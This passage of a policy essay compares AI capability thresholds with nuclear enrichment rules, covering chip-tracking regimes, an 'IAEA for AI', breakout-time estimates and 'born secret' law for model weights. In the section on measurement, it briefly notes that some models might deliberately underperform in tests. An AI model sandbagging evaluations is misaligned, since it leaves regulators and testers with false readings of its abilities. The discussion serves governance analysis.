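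Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. If a company in 2029 could build a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview for $20 million, a $1 billion threshold would miss it. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from such models. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They doubt that strict controls on using and possessing models would work for long without close international cooperation.

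Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this manageable because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and because an attempt by one of the few well-known developers would be obvious.

A regime based on spending would still need capability thresholds. A duty to report "major new capabilities" is unclear until someone defines which abilities count as major, and a regulator that can demand stronger security has to know when to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, though they urge caution while experts still disagree about what those abilities are and how to recognise them. Such a clause would cover the $20 million hacking model, but it would also restore some of the incentive not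 to look for dangerous abilities, unless the law also required small developers to test for them.

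## How far the comparison with enriched uranium holds

Nuclear law already restricts a material because of what it could do, even though highly enriched uranium can power a submarine as well as a bomb. Fakewhale's *The Enrichment Threshold* (2026), an essay about creative tools written after the June directive against Anthropic, suggests that a model's capability might work the same way. In its words, enrichment is "a concentration, not a transformation". Uranium at 4% and at 90% is the same element with the same chemistry, but the law treats the first as reactor fuel and the second as bomb material. Similarly, a strong model may be the same kind of software as a weak one and still belong in a different legal class because it can do more. (The essay also places Anthropic's models under the arms-traffic rules. That is wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

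By the essay's own account, its example runs "in the opposite direction". An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235, whereas Anthropic produced Mythos 5 by leaving out Fable 5's classifiers, which pass risky questions to a weaker model. The two models have identical weights. If capability corresponds to enrichment, both are at the same level, which they reached during training.

Used reactor fuel is a closer match for Fable 5. Highly enriched uranium in used fuel is still highly enriched, but the radioactive waste mixed with it delays a weapon-maker. Classifiers similarly slow down people who want to misuse the model, which may justify lighter rules, but they leave its capability unchanged. They are easier to bypass than the waste, because a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would leave the classifiers behind on Anthropic's servers, whereas stolen fuel would still contain the waste.

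### Seven properties of uranium

| Question | Enriched uranium | AI model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a single scale? | Yes, the percentage of uranium-235 | No, abilities can improve separately | For one ability at a time |
| Can outsiders measure the level? | Yes, from a sample | Yes, with access, but a low score proves little | Partly |
| Does the level limit what is physically possible? | Yes, below about 6% | There is no known equivalent | No |
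| Does quantity matter? | Yes | One copy is enough, but running it takes chips | For computing power only |
| Can people copy it? | No | Yes | No |
| Does most of the work lie below the line? | Yes, about nine tenths at 20% | Usually | Yes |
| Do civil and military uses separate along the scale? | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly not |

Uranium samples can be ranked by enrichment, but two AI models are harder to rank if one is better at hacking and the other at biology. A composite index hides that difference. A scale for one ability, such as the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, does not. Nuclear law has separate rules for plutonium, to which enrichment is irrelevant, and an AI law could likewise set separate thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

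A laboratory with a uranium sample can measure its enrichment without the owner's help. AI testers need the developer to give them the model, and their results depend on the time and tools they use. Some models might also underperform in a test, which uranium cannot do. Both kinds of measurement require access, however. Nobody disputes how to measure the uranium Iran has enriched to 60%, but the IAEA cannot verify the stockpile because its inspectors cannot reach it.

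The strongest argument for classifying uranium by its enrichment is that below about 6%, no amount of it will sustain an explosive chain reaction, however skilled the bomb-maker is. But an AI model that fails to break into a network might succeed with more computing time, better tools or a skilled hacker's help. Its danger also depends on its victims' defences. A model that finds today's software flaws will be less dangerous once maintainers have fixed them, while uranium enriched to 90% will be as usable in a bomb decades from now as it is today. AI thresholds therefore need revising more often than enrichment thresholds.

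A gram of 90% uranium is too little to make a bomb, but a single copy of a model's weights contains the model's full ability. Quantity still matters for models because running them takes chips, and an attacker with more chips can make more attempts or run hundreds of copies together. A rule could therefore combine a capability threshold with a limit on the computing power used to run the model, much as American export rules in the 1950s limited both the enrichment and the quantity of uranium. A university running a hacking model on one server might then have fewer duties than a company running 10,000 copies. Limiting computing power would work less well for biological weapons, because a single good answer might be enough to help someone make one.

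The comparison fails most seriously on copying. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights. People can copy bomb designs too, but a design is often not enough without uranium or plutonium. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of an expensive training run and needs far less computing power to use the model than to train it.

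The accounting that nuclear inspections rely on also works poorly for models, because they can be copied. Inspectors compare the uranium a plant should have with what it does have, and a shortfall may mean that some was diverted. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector could account for every declared copy and still miss a theft.

The comparison holds best for the work needed to reach the threshold. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work needed for weapon grade. Similarly, most of the computation behind a specialised model usually goes into the general model it is based on. Anyone with the weights of a model just below a cyber threshold may therefore be close to crossing it. But nobody has a formula for the remaining work on a model, as engineers do for the separative work left in enriching uranium. The computation needed for a given AI ability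 also keeps falling, whereas the separative work needed for a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium stays the same as long as the enrichment levels of the feed and tails do not change.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that nuclear controls are much easier because civil and military uses are separate. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, but the same AI system could help a scientist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. The paper overstates the case by saying that enrichment to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, since some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium. Still, most power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5% and most weapons use about 90%, although new reactors that need fuel just below 20% narrow the gap. Hacking ability has no similar gap between peaceful and harmful levels, because people who defend networks also need the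 most capable models.

Fakewhale attributes the lack of separation to the structure of the models. An enrichment plant can separate one isotope from another, but the weights of Mythos 5 have no distinct section for offensive skills that Anthropic could remove. For a few abilities, it may still be possible to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in making a pathogen more contagious, so a threshold for that ability would restrict little useful work in biology. But the same model might also write software and translate letters, and a rule on the whole model would restrict those uses too.

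### A nuclear-style regime or a legal category

Debates about the comparison often merge two claims. One is that AI needs something like the nuclear regime, with treaties, inspectors and control over materials. The other is that a level of capability can serve as a legal category. The EU's AI Act relies only on the second claim, since it defines a class by capability but has no system for tracking chips around the world. Many proposals modelled on nuclear control, by contrast, restrict chips without setting a capability threshold.

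In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Governments would track the chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to dangerous groups. Sastry and colleagues instead compare training with enrichment, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. That seems the better match, since a chip, like a centrifuge, can be reused.

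Both comparisons rely on chips being physical objects that inspectors can count. Sastry and colleagues add that chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. Each dual-use good that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. But chips are not radioactive, so border officials would find them harder to detect than nuclear material.

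Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible regime in which an International AI Agency would set safeguards, check that countries followed them and help share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and auditors could send cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

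Belfield accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct, but relies on compute because governments can know the amount before training. Belfield also concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, again called for an "IAEA for AI" at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026). In May, the company supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026).

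Kahn and Horowitz, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), reject this model for three reasons:

- AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, most of them commercial.
- Countries cannot cut others off from AI as they can from plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers already move advanced chips, competitors may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
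- Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Kahn and Horowitz prefer adapting existing institutions and setting technical standards, as governments do for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

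The dispute about chips is mainly about time. Kahn and Horowitz think that export controls give a country a temporary lead and that the important question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues also expect capable AI to spread as hardware and algorithms improve, and suggest that chip controls may only delay others from getting an ability. If so, a chip regime could give software maintainers time to prepare, but it could not keep an ability scarce for decades the way the nuclear regime has kept bombs scarce.

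These objections weaken the case for capability thresholds much less than the case for a nuclear-style regime. A threshold can help decide who must test a model or protect its weights even if other countries can build an equally good one. A threshold also does not require a sudden jump in strategic value, just as the 20% line for uranium does not mark a sudden change in the metal. The breadth of AI's uses is a stronger objection to thresholds, because any rule on a capable model will affect many harmless users.

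*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not depend on the technologies being alike. One example comes from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a chip regime run by the countries that already lead in AI could meet the same suspicion.

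The comparison can also help with questions other than classification. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of an AI company's head to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons considers the parallel a useful warning against leaving such decisions to one person.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools for possible use on AI. Judging each tool individually is more useful than asking whether AI is like uranium, because the answer depends on the tool. Serial numbers and seals could work on chips, but radiation detection could not.

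In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage uses Iran's case to argue that inspecting data centres would not by itself prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report that a country has locked them out, but other governments have to decide what to do about it. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider domestic rules the more urgent task.

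### Breakout time for AI

Some supporters of a pause in AI development borrow another idea from nuclear policy, breakout time. For uranium, this is the minimum time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. The calculation is fairly simple:

breakout time = remaining separative work / separative work the country can do per year

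Suppose a country wants 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%, and its plant can do 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. If the leftover uranium, or tails, contains 0.3% uranium-235, the plant would need about 13 months starting from natural uranium, just over four months with enough uranium at 4%, and nine days with enough at 60%. Negotiators can lengthen the time by limiting the stockpile, its enrichment level or the number of centrifuges.

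An AI pause could similarly cap capability far enough below the dangerous level that a secret project would need at least two or three years to close the gap. This would give officials more time to detect and stop a project that broke the rules than a threshold set at the dangerous ability itself. If methods improved or someone published a stronger model, the authority in charge could lower the cap or reduce the number of chips each developer may hold.

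The difficulty is that the remaining work shrinks. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations with current methods, and a secret project can perform 10²⁶ a year. With no progress in methods, it would need ten years. If training becomes g times more efficient each year and the project waits s years before it starts training, the total time is:

T = s + 10/gˢ

At a 2.5-fold yearly gain, the fastest plan is to wait about 2.4 years and then train for 1.1, for a total of 3.5 years. At a fourfold gain, the total is 2.6 years. A pause that also stopped research on training methods would slow this progress, but officials could not be sure that all such research had stopped. The formula also leaves out the use of existing models to help build new ones, which has no equivalent in uranium enrichment because enriched uranium does not speed up a centrifuge.

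An undeclared data centre would shorten the breakout time further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how many AI chips governments would be unable to find quickly, and warns that they may have to monitor more computing power over time as dangerous models need less of it. Breakout time is therefore a good reason to set an AI limit below the level at which models become dangerous, but any estimate of it for AI would be much less reliable than the figure for uranium.

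### Secret from the moment of creation

American law also has a nuclear category for information rather than material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing nuclear material, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, explains that "Restricted Data" now mostly concerns weapon design, while "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified, generally concerns how the military uses the weapons.

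Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that restricted data is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a classified document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. It is a crime to communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

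The government used this power in 1979 against the magazine *The Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and gathered public information for an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction later that month. The government conceded that much of the science was public, but argued that the article brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

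The Progressive replied that its article would not cause the immediate, direct and irreparable harm that could justify censoring the press. The government eventually dropped the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and the magazine printed the article in its November issue. The injunction was one of the few in American history to stop publication of a story, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Because the appeal ended without a ruling on the merits, the case is weak authority for applying the law to AI.

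Zhang and Henderson nevertheless think the Act could apply. If a model answers a question with instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the answer may be restricted data, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources, as Morland did. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the restricted data might be only the answer, which a filter could block. But if the company publishes the weights and anyone can extract the information from them, the weights might be restricted data from the moment training put the information there.

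A developer's own safety warnings could count against it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company that had publicly predicted nuclear risks from its models would find it harder to deny that it had reason to believe the information could injure the United States. If courts accepted this argument, companies might be less willing to publish their test results.

Restricted data, unlike a capability threshold, is defined by subject matter. A weak model that had memorised a secret bomb design could fall under the Act, while a model that excelled at hacking but knew nothing about nuclear weapons would not. The two approaches become more alike when a model can work out the secret for itself. Zhang and Henderson want official evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools to do their own research. Most companies would find it hard to test for that ability,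 because only people with access to the secret could tell whether the model's answer was right. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers a formal way to have their models evaluated, since informal contact with officials works only for a few large laboratories.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for a new law that would classify dangerous AI research. They expect the First Amendment to be the main obstacle. A ban on publishing research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing system for releasing models would probably survive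 a challenge. If they are right, the government could more easily require a licence for a model above a capability threshold than keep the research behind it secret.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest paying more attention to later steps towards harm. For a nuclear weapon, one such step is obtaining uranium or plutonium, which governments can still control after the design has leaked. A cyberattack requires no comparable material, so once a capable model is public, protection has to come mostly from the defences of the systems it might be used to attack.
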